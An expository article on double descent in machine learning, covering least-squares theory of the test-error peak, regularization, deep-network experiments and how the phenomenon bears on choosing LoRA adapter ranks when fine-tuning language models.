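# Double descent in fine-tuning large language models

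## Background: test loss, capacity and low-rank adapters

Double descent is a pattern in machine learning in which a model's error on new data falls, then rises, then falls again as the model gets larger. The rise comes near the size at which the model can just fit all of its training data. Much of the evidence comes from linear models and from neural networks trained from scratch, often to classify small images. Language models are usually developed differently. A developer trains a large general model once on an enormous body of text, then fine-tunes it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples of the intended task. The older results do not settle whether double descent appears during fine-tuning, a question that matters to anyone deciding how much of the model to adjust.

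### Training loss, test loss and the U-shaped curve

A loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Training loss is its average over the examples used for training, and test loss is its average over examples kept out of training. A training procedure uses only the training loss to adjust the model, but its user wants a low test loss.

The usual loss for language models is negative log-likelihood, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, measured in nats. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 nats and a probability of 0.4 gives 0.92, so halving the probability adds 0.69 nats. If the average loss over a test set rises by 0.69 nats, the geometric mean of those probabilities has halved. Confident mistakes produce large losses, such as 4.6 nats when the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01, so test loss can climb steeply while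 the share of correct answers barely changes.

Capacity is how wide a range of training data, including data with random labels, a model and its training procedure can fit. A model with too little capacity underfits, meaning it misses real structure and does badly on both training examples and new ones. A model with a lot of capacity can also fit quirks of its training set, such as a mislabelled example, and carry them over into its predictions on new data. This is called overfitting, and it shows up as training loss that keeps falling while test loss rises. Test loss plotted against capacity is then U-shaped, and the textbook advice is to choose the capacity where it is lowest.

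Statisticians explain the U by splitting the error into parts. Suppose the true answer at a point $x$ is $f(x)$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and that $\hat f(x;S)$ is the prediction of a model trained on a random training set $S$. As Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets it out, the expected squared error is

$$\underbrace{\left(\mathbb{E}_S \hat f(x;S) - f(x)\right)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\left(\hat f(x;S) - \mathbb{E}_S \hat f(x;S)\right)^2}_{\text{variance}} + \sigma^2 .$$

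If we train the same kind of model on many different samples, bias is how far the average of those models lies from the true function $f$, and variance is how much the individual models scatter around that average. The noise term would remain even if a model matched $f$ exactly. In the classical account, more capacity lowers bias and raises variance, and the two effects balance at the bottom of the U. The identity is exact for squared error but only a guide for negative log-likelihood, where the terms do not simply add up.

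The identity also doesn't determine how variance changes as models grow, and variance can't be inferred from a test curve either. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that test error and bias can both fall while variance is still rising, so claims about variance require measuring it directly.

### The shape and the name

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), which appeared in a journal the following year. They set out to explain why neural networks often predicted well even though practitioners routinely trained them until they fitted every training example, which textbooks called overfitting. They proposed keeping the U-shaped curve of test loss against capacity and extending the plot to higher capacities.

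As capacity grows, test loss on the extended curve first falls to the pre-peak minimum, which is the bottom of the classical U-shaped curve. It then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the smallest capacity at which the model fits its training set exactly, including any wrong labels. Experimenters usually count 99% training accuracy as an exact fit. After the peak, test loss falls again as capacity continues to grow, and this is called the second descent.

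In one experiment, Belkin and colleagues used 10,000 images of handwritten digits to train a two-layer network whose first layer was fixed at random values, so training only set the weights on the features that layer produced. As they added features, test error first fell and then rose. At 10,000 features, one for each image, the model fitted the training data exactly but could not classify new digits. With more features, test error fell sharply and ended up below its earlier minimum. An ordinary network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits in ten classes, showed a similar curve with its threshold near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units.

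Zhao describes the peak as a spike in variance, because a model that can only just fit its data is extremely sensitive to the noise in them. This is consistent with the decomposition above but contradicts the assumption that variance always grows with capacity.

In the experiments of Belkin and colleagues, the second descent typically ended below the minimum test loss reached before the peak, so the largest model was the best. Test loss can also fall a long way from a high peak and still end above that earlier minimum. The curve then has a second descent, but the small model remains the better choice. Much of the later evidence depends on this distinction between whether a second descent happens and how far it goes.

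Double descent was observed before it was named. Belkin and colleagues suggested that earlier researchers had overlooked it, but *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) lists a few who had reported it. Vallet and co-workers showed it experimentally in 1989, for linear classifiers on artificial data. Opper and co-workers gave a first theoretical result in 1990, and in 2000 Duin published curves on real data that look much like the modern ones. The 1989 work varied the number of training examples and held the model fixed, whereas Belkin and colleagues varied the model and held the number of examples fixed. Loog and colleagues attribute both results to the same effect, because what matters is the amount of data relative to the complexity of the model. They also point out that some methods don't show double descent. In the early experiments, a linear support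 vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest margin between classes, improved steadily with no peak.

Large language models also seem to avoid double descent, at least during pretraining. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale. They suggest the reason is regularization, which is any practice that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely, such as stopping training early. Another possible reason is the amount of data. Belkin and colleagues estimated that exactly fitting a million images in a thousand classes might take a billion parameters, more than many image models of the time had, and concluded that the ordinary U-shaped curve was the better guide in such cases. Pretraining on trillions of words looks like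 one of these cases, but fine-tuning a model with billions of weights on a few thousand examples does not, so the absence of a peak in pretraining is weak evidence about fine-tuning.

### Two ways for test loss to rise again

"Test loss rises again" can describe two parts of a curve. One is the climb from the pre-peak minimum to the peak. The other is a rise at the largest capacities, after the second descent or in place of it. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) named this later rise the final ascent in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*. They trained image classifiers of increasing width on data with label noise, where a known share of the labels was wrong. With enough noise, and 20% could be enough, the best width was an intermediate one, and the full curve either went down, up, down and up or was a U.

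Their explanation comes from a linear model in which the variance has two sources. The part that would exist with clean labels rises and then falls as the model widens, while the part due to wrong labels only rises. When noise is high relative to the number of examples, the increase from wrong labels eventually outweighs the decrease in the other part. More data weakens this effect. Stronger regularization, surprisingly, makes it more visible, because it lowers the loss more at intermediate widths than at large ones.

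When test loss is rising toward a peak, a much larger model might do better, but when it is in a final ascent, a much larger model would do worse. Someone who has tested only a few sizes and sees the loss going up cannot tell from that alone which rise it is. Training accuracy helps, since a model that does not yet fit its training labels has not reached the interpolation threshold. It does not settle the question, because the highest test loss may not fall exactly at the threshold.

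### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. A matrix $W$ with $p$ rows and $d$ columns turns a list of $d$ numbers into a list of $p$ numbers. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry of these matrices, along with the rest of the model's weights. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, that meant storing another 175 billion numbers for each new task. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which needs less storage and has become a standard tool.

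LoRA leaves $W$ frozen and trains a correction beside it. For an input $x$ the adapted layer computes

$$Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx ,$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, $B$ has $p$ rows and $r$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a constant. $A$ squeezes the $d$ input numbers down to $r$, and $B$ spreads those $r$ numbers out over the $p$ outputs. The number $r$ is the rank of the adapter. It limits how many independent directions the correction can have: at rank 1 every column of $BA$ is a multiple of one single column. After training, one can add the correction into $W$ once and for all, so the adapted model runs no slower than the original.

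Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a task requires in a model's weights is close to low-rank. Their results on GPT-3 gave some support to this hypothesis. When they adapted two of the attention matrices in each layer for turning questions into database queries, accuracy stayed between 73.3% and 73.8% at every rank they tried from 1 to 64.

Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the product $BA$ is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the pretrained one. The two matrices cannot both start at zero. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapted weights, the gradient for $B$ is proportional to $GA^{\top}$ and the gradient for $A$ to $B^{\top}G$, so both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would change. With only $B$ at zero, the first step changes $B$, and after that both matrices can change. Swapping the roles also works,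 but Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, found that it does worse on average, probably because it works only with smaller learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training step). The adapted model also doesn't have to start identical to the pretrained one. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Zero Initialization*, gave both matrices random values and found that training generally corrected the small disturbance this adds to the pretrained weights. Starting $B$ at zero is still convenient for comparing ranks, because every adapted model starts out the same, with the same test loss.

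The factor $\alpha/r$ is meant to keep the size of the correction from growing with the rank. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that the product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ rank-1 pieces, each of which receives the same expected update at the first step. Dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average, so the expected first change is the same at every rank. In the company's experiments, the early training curves for different ranks were so close that the researchers worried a bug was making the program ignore the rank.

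*A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) proposes a factor of $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$ instead of the conventional $\alpha/r$, arguing that dividing by $r$ damps large adapters so much that changing the rank has little effect on the fine-tuning loss. Other recent work uses a constant factor. The choice affects any experiment on rank. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) show in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* that with a constant factor of 1 and $B$ initialized to zero, as is usual, the best learning rate shrinks as $1/\sqrt{r}$, so an adapter with four times the rank needs half the learning rate. An experimenter who raises the rank without adjusting the learning rate may therefore be changing the quality of the training as well as the capacity. After more than 3,000 runs, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) concluded in *A Unified Study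 of LoRA Variants* that LoRA and its variants are far more sensitive to the learning rate than to their other settings.

The savings are easy to work out. An adapter of rank $r$ on a $p \times d$ matrix has $r(p+d)$ trainable weights, against $pd$ in the matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a plausible size in a model with several billion weights:

| | Trainable weights | Share of the matrix |
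|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| Rank 8 | 65,536 | 0.39% |
| Rank 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% |
| The matrix itself | 16,777,216 | 100% |

At rank 2,048, the adapter would have as many weights as the matrix, although it could not reproduce every possible correction until rank 4,096. Even at rank 1, the lowest possible, an adapter on a large model has many weights. According to Thinking Machines, a rank-1 adapter on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has about 3 million. With 5,000 training examples, that is about 600 weights per example.

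### Choosing a rank

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model to sort customer messages into categories, using 5,000 messages that its staff labelled in a hurry, some of them wrongly. It tries adapters of a few different ranks. Test loss is lowest at the smallest rank and rises with rank, while the larger adapters fit nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones.

The classical view is that the company should go back to the small adapter, because every further increase in rank gives the model more room to memorize bad labels. Ma (2026), in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, explains that double descent leads to the opposite advice, which is to raise the rank once past the peak. Label noise makes the peak higher, so a wrong choice does more harm. The company could also use dense fine-tuning, which trains every weight of the matrices that the adapter would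 have adapted. If the second descent gives a worthwhile improvement only at ranks where the adapter has more weights than those matrices, the main reason for using an adapter is gone.

Before Ma's experiments, researchers had compared adapter ranks, and some had studied adapters trained on noisy labels. But by Ma's account, nobody had located the interpolation threshold along the rank axis, measured test loss beyond the rank at which an adapter can express any correction, and compared the results with dense fine-tuning of the same matrices.

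## Why test error peaks where a model can just fit its data

Least-squares regression is the simplest setting in which test error peaks at the interpolation threshold, and its full test-error curve can be derived exactly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) plots the curves for a linear model and ResNet-18, a standard image network. Both show double descent, so the effect is not specific to deep learning. The linear case explains why the peak occurs, how high it gets and what removes it, although parts of the explanation change for the losses and networks used in practice.

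### The error on each side of the threshold

Suppose each example has $p$ independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1. Such features are rarely useful in practice, as *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) notes, but they keep the algebra simple. The answer is $y = x\cdot w + e$, where $w$ is a list of $p$ true weights and $e$ is noise of variance $s^2$. Training on $n$ examples, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$, produces fitted weights $\hat w$. On a new example, the prediction differs from the noiseless answer by $x\cdot(\hat w - w)$. The average square of this difference over new examples is $\lVert \hat w - w\rVert^2$, which is the excess error, or the test error beyond the $s^2$ that no model can avoid.

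With fewer features than examples, least squares has one solution, $\hat w = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$. Its error comes entirely from noise, because substituting for $y$ gives $\hat w - w = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top e$. The average squared length of this vector is $s^2$ times the sum of the diagonal entries of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$, again on average. Each entry belongs to one feature. It equals 1 divided by the squared length of whatever part of that feature's column the other $p-1$ columns cannot reproduce. The leftover part is a Gaussian vector with only $n-p+1$ dimensions to vary in, and the average of 1 over its squared length is $1/(n-p-1)$. Adding up the $p$ entries gives

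$$\text{excess error} = \frac{s^2\,p}{n-p-1} \qquad (p \le n-2).$$

With more features than examples, infinitely many choices of $\hat w$ fit the training data exactly. The standard choice is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest $\lVert \hat w\rVert$, which is $\hat w = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$. It makes two kinds of error. The $n$ examples span only $n$ of the $p$ possible directions, and $\hat w$ is zero in all the others, so on average it misses a share $1-n/p$ of the true signal $\lVert w\rVert^2$. The noise adds an error that follows from the earlier argument with rows and columns exchanged. Together,

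$$\text{excess error} = \lVert w\rVert^2\left(1-\frac{n}{p}\right) + \frac{s^2\,n}{p-n-1} \qquad (p \ge n+2).$$

Breiman and Freedman worked out the first formula in 1983. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, proved the second and showed that the average error is infinite when $p$ is $n-1$, $n$ or $n+1$. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived the same curve for large $n$ without assuming that the features are Gaussian.

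For 100 examples, noise variance 1 and a signal $\lVert w\rVert^2$ of 5, the formulas give:

| Features | Error from noise | Error from lost signal | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 98 | 98.0 | 0 | 98.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.45 | 11.6 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 2.50 | 3.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 4.50 | 4.61 |

Going from 90 to 98 features multiplies the error nearly tenfold. By 200 features the noise adds no more error than it did at 50, and by 1,000 it adds almost none. Meanwhile, the lost signal grows, so the total error rises again after 200. A model that always predicted zero would have an excess error of 5, only slightly worse than the model with 1,000 features. Hastie and colleagues show that, for large $n$, the minimum-norm fit never beats predicting zero if the signal is no stronger than the noise.

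### Where the first descent comes from

This model's error has a peak and a second descent but no first descent. Below the threshold the error only rises, from zero at $p=0$, because each row of the table describes a separate task in which the model includes every relevant feature. Someone choosing a model size faces one fixed task, in which a small model leaves out features that matter.

Let $m$ be the squared length of the true weights on the missing features. Belkin, Hsu and Xu show that missing features raise test error in two ways. The model cannot predict their contribution, which adds $m$ to the test error, and during training that contribution acts like extra noise, so $s^2+m$ replaces $s^2$ in both formulas. Adding features reduces $m$, but adding them in random order does not produce a first descent, because the growing effect of noise outweighs the gain from the start. Below the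 threshold, test error is then lowest with no features.

A first descent requires the early features to be more useful than the later ones. Hastie and colleagues give an example in which the missing signal shrinks as a power of $1+p/n$. If the total signal is 5 and the missing part is $5(1+p/n)^{-1.5}$, the exact formulas with $n=100$ and $s^2=1$ give:

| Features | 0 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 350 | 1,000 |
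|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess error | 5.00 | 4.93 | 6.52 | 31.0 | 31.3 | 4.96 | 4.33 | 4.64 |

This is a full double descent curve, although its first descent is tiny. The second descent ends below the pre-peak minimum, so a model past the peak has the lowest test error here. When usefulness is more concentrated in the first few features, the small model has lower error. Belkin, Hsu and Xu computed a case with 40 examples and 100 features, in which the squared weight of the $j$-th feature was proportional to $1/j^2$. The best model size was below the threshold.

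The error also rises between 350 and 1,000 features. Xue and colleagues traced their final ascent to wrong labels, but this one occurs because the minimum-norm rule loses more of the signal as the model grows. It depends on the features being unrelated to one another. Hastie and colleagues also studied features that are all noisy measurements of a few hidden variables. In that case, each additional feature helps average out the measurement noise, so the error keeps falling past the threshold and the largest model is best. In linear theory, a peak near $p=n$ is hard to avoid without regularization, but the error far beyond it depends on how the signal is spread over the features.

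### How a small amount of noise becomes a large error

The singular value decomposition shows where the explosion comes from. It breaks $X$ into separate directions. Direction $i$ has a unit vector $v_i$ among the features, a matching pattern $u_i$ across the training examples, and a singular value $\sigma_i$ that measures how much the examples vary in that direction. On a new example $x$, the noise shifts the prediction by

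$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,(u_i\cdot e)\,(v_i\cdot x).$$

Dividing by $\sigma_i$ causes high test error when $\sigma_i$ is small. Suppose the training examples barely vary in some direction, with a singular value of 0.01, and the noise along the matching pattern is 1. The fitted weight in this direction has to be wrong by 100 to reproduce that noise exactly. The predictions still match the training labels because the training examples vary so little in that direction, but a new example that moves by 1 in the same direction gets a prediction that is off by 100.

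In *Double Descent Demystified*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) explain why tiny singular values appear near $p=n$. Each new training example partly overlaps with the earlier ones, so it adds less variation in a new direction. When the number of examples equals the number of features, the last example would need to vary strongly in the one direction the others had missed, which is unlikely. At least one direction therefore has a small but nonzero variation. With fewer examples than features, the directions missed by every example have no variation, and the minimum-norm solution sets its weights there to zero. With many more examples than features, the later examples add variation in every direction. For large Gaussian matrices, the smallest singular value is close to $|\sqrt p - \sqrt n|$. With 100 examples, that is about 4.1 at 200 features, 0.5 at 110, and almost zero at 100.

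At $p=n$ the bad fit is also unavoidable, because only one set of weights fits the data exactly. With more features, many sets do. Take a single training example whose $p$ features are all $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose its answer contains noise of 1. With one feature, the noise shifts that feature's weight by 1, and every later prediction is off by 1. With 100 features, the noise shifts each weight in the minimum-norm solution by only 0.01. On a new example with random signs, these small errors mostly cancel and add up to about 0.1. The same spreading explains the lost signal. If only one of the 100 features mattered, the minimum-norm solution would give it a hundredth of its true weight.

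### Three ingredients of the peak

The formula above multiplies three quantities, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a peak requires all of them to be large in the same direction:

1. The training examples vary only slightly in some direction, so $1/\sigma_i$ is large.
2. New examples vary substantially in that direction.
3. Even the best possible linear model would leave errors on the training answers, and those errors have a large component along the matching pattern.

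They tested this on artificial data and on three small public datasets about life expectancy, Californian house prices and diabetes. They varied the ratio of $p$ to $n$ by changing the number of training examples while keeping the features fixed. Ordinary regression produced a sharp spike in test error at the threshold on all three real datasets. The researchers then removed one condition for the peak at a time. They discarded singular values below a cutoff, restricted the test examples to the main directions of the training data, or replaced the answers with those of a linear model so that a perfect fit existed. Each change removed the peak on every dataset.

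The third result shows that a peak can occur without random noise or wrong labels. Any pattern that the model cannot represent acts like noise during training, as missing features did in the formula of Belkin, Hsu and Xu. Clean labels therefore make a peak smaller, but they rule it out only if the model can represent the true relationship exactly.

### Why gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution

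The second descent depends on choosing a good exact fit, since other exact fits can be arbitrarily bad. Nobody has to impose this choice when training by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights repeatedly in whatever direction lowers the training loss fastest. For squared loss, each step adds a multiple of

$$X^\top(y - X\hat w),$$

which is a weighted sum of the training examples. If the weights start at zero, they remain a weighted sum of the training examples throughout.

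Only one exact fit has this form. Every other exact fit equals it plus some vector at right angles to all the training examples. Adding such a vector leaves the training predictions unchanged but increases the norm of the weights, so gradient descent that starts from zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest norm. Hastie and colleagues note that the step size must be small enough for training to converge. From any other starting point, gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest to that point, which matters when training starts from pretrained weights.

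### When fitting the noise does little harm

In the first table, the noise became harmless only as the signal disappeared. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) showed when a minimum-norm fit can make the noise harmless without losing the signal. They call overfitting benign when a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts almost as well as the best linear model.

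Benign overfitting needs features with very unequal variances. A few directions with large variance carry the signal, and a very large number of directions with small variance absorb the noise. A wrong weight on a feature that hardly varies has little effect on predictions. To make this precise, let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances in the different directions, and let $T_k = \lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \dots$ be the total variance left after the first $k$. Two measures of how many directions remain are

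$$r_k = \frac{T_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{T_k^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2 + \lambda_{k+2}^2 + \dots}.$$

If all the remaining variances are equal, both measures simply count the remaining directions. Let $k$ be the smallest number for which $r_k$ is at least a constant multiple of $n$. When $k$ is well below $n$, the error from noise is, up to constant factors,

$$s^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R_k}\right).$$

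The first part is the ordinary error from estimating $k$ weights from $n$ examples. The second is the error from fitting noise in the remaining directions, and it shrinks as the number of those directions grows. The fit must also preserve the signal, which requires $r_0$, the total variance divided by the largest variance, to be small compared with $n$.

A dataset of 1,000 examples might have ten directions of variance 1 and a million of variance 0.00001. Each group has a total variance of 10, so $r_0$ is 20, or 2% of $n$. With $k=10$, the two parts of the error from noise are 0.01 and 0.001. All the conditions hold comfortably. If the million small directions had variance 1 instead, $r_0$ would be about 1,000 times $n$ and the fit would lose nearly all the signal.

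Bartlett and colleagues found that, for a fixed, infinite sequence of variances, overfitting is benign only for a narrow range of decay rates. If the variances fall as $1/k^{a}$ times a power of the logarithm of $k$, overfitting is benign only when $a=1$ and the logarithmic factor is suitable. The range is much wider when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. Having more parameters than examples is therefore necessary but not sufficient for benign overfitting.

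### A well-tuned penalty removes the peak

Ridge regression discourages large weights by adding a penalty $\rho\lVert \hat w\rVert^2$ to the sum of squared training errors. In each direction, this replaces the multiplier $1/\sigma_i$ with $\sigma_i/(\sigma_i^2+\rho)$. With $\rho=20$, the multiplier for a singular value of 0.01 falls from 100 to 0.0005, while the multiplier for a singular value of 10 falls only from 0.1 to 0.083. The penalty therefore suppresses the directions that cause the peak and has little effect on those that the data determine well.

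*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proved that the best penalty removes double descent in the Gaussian model. For a fixed set of features, the best penalty is $\rho = ps^2/\lVert w\rVert^2$ regardless of the number of examples, and with this penalty, adding examples never increases the expected error. The paper also proved that if models of different sizes see random projections of the same input, a larger model with its best penalty never has a higher expected error than a smaller one.

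With the best penalty, the large-$n$ formula of Hastie and colleagues gives an excess error of 1.79 at 100 features in the first table's model, where the error without a penalty was infinite. In the model with missing features, the best penalty gives 3.90 at 50 features, 3.68 at 100 and 4.01 at 300. The lowest error is now near the old peak, and it is below the 4.33 reached in the second descent without a penalty. Hastie and colleagues noticed this reversal in their own examples. They also showed that choosing the penalty by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out some training data for testing, does as well in the limit as using the ideal value. A peak can therefore be a sign of poor regularization, and tuning the penalty is an alternative to moving to a much larger model.

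The guarantee has limits. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a case with one clean feature and one very noisy one, where even the best penalty gave a slightly higher error with two examples than with one. For neural networks they had only experiments. They trained five-layer image classifiers of different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, without adding label noise. Networks with little or no penalty showed double descent. With the best penalty for each width, test error fell almost steadily as width increased, but no single penalty was best for every width. An experiment that holds the penalty fixed while the model grows can therefore produce a peak that tuning would have removed. Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty.

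### What changes with cross-entropy loss and neural networks

Language models use cross-entropy, the classification form of negative log-likelihood, which has a different threshold from squared loss. Squared loss reaches zero only when every prediction equals its target, while cross-entropy can approach zero as soon as the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the weights gives every training example the right class. *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification* (2020) and *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (2020) both place the peak for logistic loss, which is cross-entropy with two classes, at the point where the data become separable. That point depends on the data as well as on the number of parameters, so $p=n$ does not reliably predict it. The usual experimental criterion of 99% training accuracy is a closer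 approximation.

Beyond this threshold no finite set of weights minimizes the loss, because larger weights always make correct predictions more confident. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that the weights of a linear classifier grow without limit while their direction converges to the one with the maximum margin, the widest gap between the classes. Maximum margin thus plays the role of minimum norm. The result is specific to gradient descent, and adaptive methods such as Adam, commonly used to train language models, can lead to a different solution.

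The growing weights can raise test loss without changing test accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer log-odds of $-3$, for a loss of about 3 nats. If further training makes all the weights ten times larger, the log-odds become $-30$ and the loss rises to about 30 nats, but accuracy stays the same because the model's answer was already wrong. The height of the test loss curve beyond the threshold therefore depends on when training stops, whereas in least squares it doesn't once training has converged.

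It is less clear whether a second descent still occurs when an exact fit needs infinitely large weights. *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification* finds a clear double descent in the share of wrong answers for both squared and logistic loss. Liu, Cai and Li (2025), in *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation*, argue that the second descent in test loss should be weak or absent when the weights must be infinitely large. They trained four neural networks to predict the time until an event, such as a patient's death, using losses based on likelihood. In one, test loss fell clearly after the peak but stayed above its earlier minimum, and in another it fell less. In the other two, it dipped briefly and then rose steeply. The two papers' findings are compatible because they concern different measures, the share of wrong answers and likelihood.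 Together they suggest that a language model's share of wrong answers could show a second descent even if its test loss does not.

Neural networks also differ from the linear models above because they learn their features during ordinary training, which none of the formulas account for. Hastie and colleagues explain that a network behaves like a linear model when training barely moves its weights. Its features are then the gradients of its output with respect to each weight, and they stay fixed. Bartlett and colleagues caution that their theorem does not directly apply even to this linear approximation, because the features violate the theorem's independence assumption.

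The number of weights also does not play the same role as $p$. Jeffares and van der Schaar warn that it may be a poor measure of complexity in nonlinear models. Even when the number of weights does predict where the peak falls, the prediction depends on the loss. According to *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022), with $K$ classes the peak appears near $Kn$ weights for squared loss, which has $K$ numbers to match per example, but near $n$ weights for cross-entropy. LoRA complicates this further because an adapter multiplies two trained matrices, so its output is not linear in its trainable weights, even when the layer it adapts is linear.

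## Double descent in networks trained from scratch

The formulas for linear models don't show whether test error peaks in the same place for a deep network, which learns its own features. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tested this on image classifiers and translation models in *Deep Double Descent*. They trained many versions of each network, differing only in size, for a long time so that those able to fit their training data would do so.

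### Image classifiers and translation models

"Deep Double Descent" (Nakkiran et al., 2019) mainly used ResNet-18 for its image experiments. It varied the network's width, meaning the number of filters in each layer, up to the standard 64 in the first layer. Each network made 4,000 passes over CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and in some runs up to 20% of the training labels were wrong. With enough wrong labels, test error fell as width increased, rose to a peak around the width where the network could just fit the training set, and then fell again. With correct labels, the curve only levelled off around that width. On CIFAR-100, test error peaked even with correct labels.

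Nakkiran and colleagues treat label noise as a way to make data harder for a model. They imagine labels scrambled by a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn. These labels would not be random, but they would act like noise and produce the same peak in test error. This agrees with the result for linear models that any pattern a model cannot represent acts like noise. According to OpenAI's short summary of the work, *Deep double descent*, the peak is smaller and easy to miss without added label noise.

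The language experiments used transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The researchers varied the length of the list of numbers that represents each token (a word or piece of a word) and scaled other layers in proportion. They trained each model for 80,000 steps on 160,000 German–English sentence pairs or 200,000 English–French pairs. On both datasets, test loss peaked at an intermediate model size without added noise.

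A peak can also appear in one measure but not another. In *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020), ResNet-18s of different widths trained on CIFAR-100 showed clear double descent in test loss but not in error rate.

Nakkiran and colleagues did find a peak in wrong answers on the same dataset, so training details matter too. An experiment can also show only part of the curve. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) varied the number of hidden units from 2 to 10,000 on handwritten digits and found only the part beyond the interpolation threshold, for every size of training set.

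### Effective model complexity

Changes to the training moved the peak even when the networks stayed the same. Adding label noise, using more examples or augmenting the images with random crops and flips all make a training set harder to fit, and all of them shifted the peak toward larger networks. A count of parameters cannot account for this. Nakkiran and colleagues proposed a measure that can, the effective model complexity of a training procedure $T$ on data from a distribution $D$:

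$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\varepsilon}(T) = \max\left\{\, n : \mathbb{E}_{S\sim D^n}\left[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))\right] \le \varepsilon \,\right\}.$$

Here $S$ is a training set of $n$ examples, $T(S)$ is the model the procedure produces from it, and $\mathrm{Error}_S$ is that model's average error on the same examples. Effective model complexity is the largest number of examples the procedure can fit almost perfectly. The researchers used $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which for a classifier means 90% training accuracy, a looser standard than the usual 99%.

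Their hypothesis depends on how this number compares with $n$, the actual number of examples. If it is well below or well above $n$, any change that raises it should lower test error. If it is close to $n$, such a change may raise or lower test error. Training for longer also raises this number, so a large enough network can pass through a peak in test error during training. Weakening weight decay, a penalty on large weights, produced a similar curve in a network of fixed width.

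The definition includes the labels, which older measures of complexity often leave out. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. Corrupting the real labels does not change it, so it cannot be used to predict that the peak will move.

The hypothesis is loose, as its authors acknowledge. They chose $\varepsilon$ by rule of thumb and could not say how wide the critical region around $n$ is, so someone who finds that a larger model does worse can always conclude that the model was in that region. Measuring effective model complexity also requires training models, which makes it easier to explain where a peak occurred than to predict where one will occur.

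### When more data makes a model worse

Adding examples usually lowers test loss, but it also moves the peak in test loss to a larger model size, so a model that easily fits the smaller dataset may barely fit the larger one and do worse. Nakkiran and colleagues found that some intermediate-sized translation transformers had higher test loss after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000. For five-layer image networks on CIFAR-10, the two effects roughly cancelled over a range of sizes, and four times as much data brought no improvement.

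The least-squares formulas show the same effect. With 100 features, a signal of 5 and noise variance 1, the excess error rises from 3.5 with 50 examples to 10.5 with 90. The extra 40 examples recover more of the signal, but they bring the model so close to its threshold that the error from noise grows about tenfold.

In the translation experiments, more data always helped if the researchers stopped each run at its lowest test loss. It hurt only when they trained models of certain sizes to completion.

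### Averaging many networks

In linear regression the peak is a spike in variance, so averaging many separately trained models should lower it. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five ResNets at each width and combined their predictions for each image by vote. This reduced the error most near the threshold.

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, extended this to five-layer networks on CIFAR-10. They replaced 20% of the training labels, and then all of them, with random ones. At each width, they compared ordinary networks with the averaged predictions from eight runs of a training method that adds random noise to every step, which keeps the weights moving among plausible settings. The averaged predictions had no pronounced peak.

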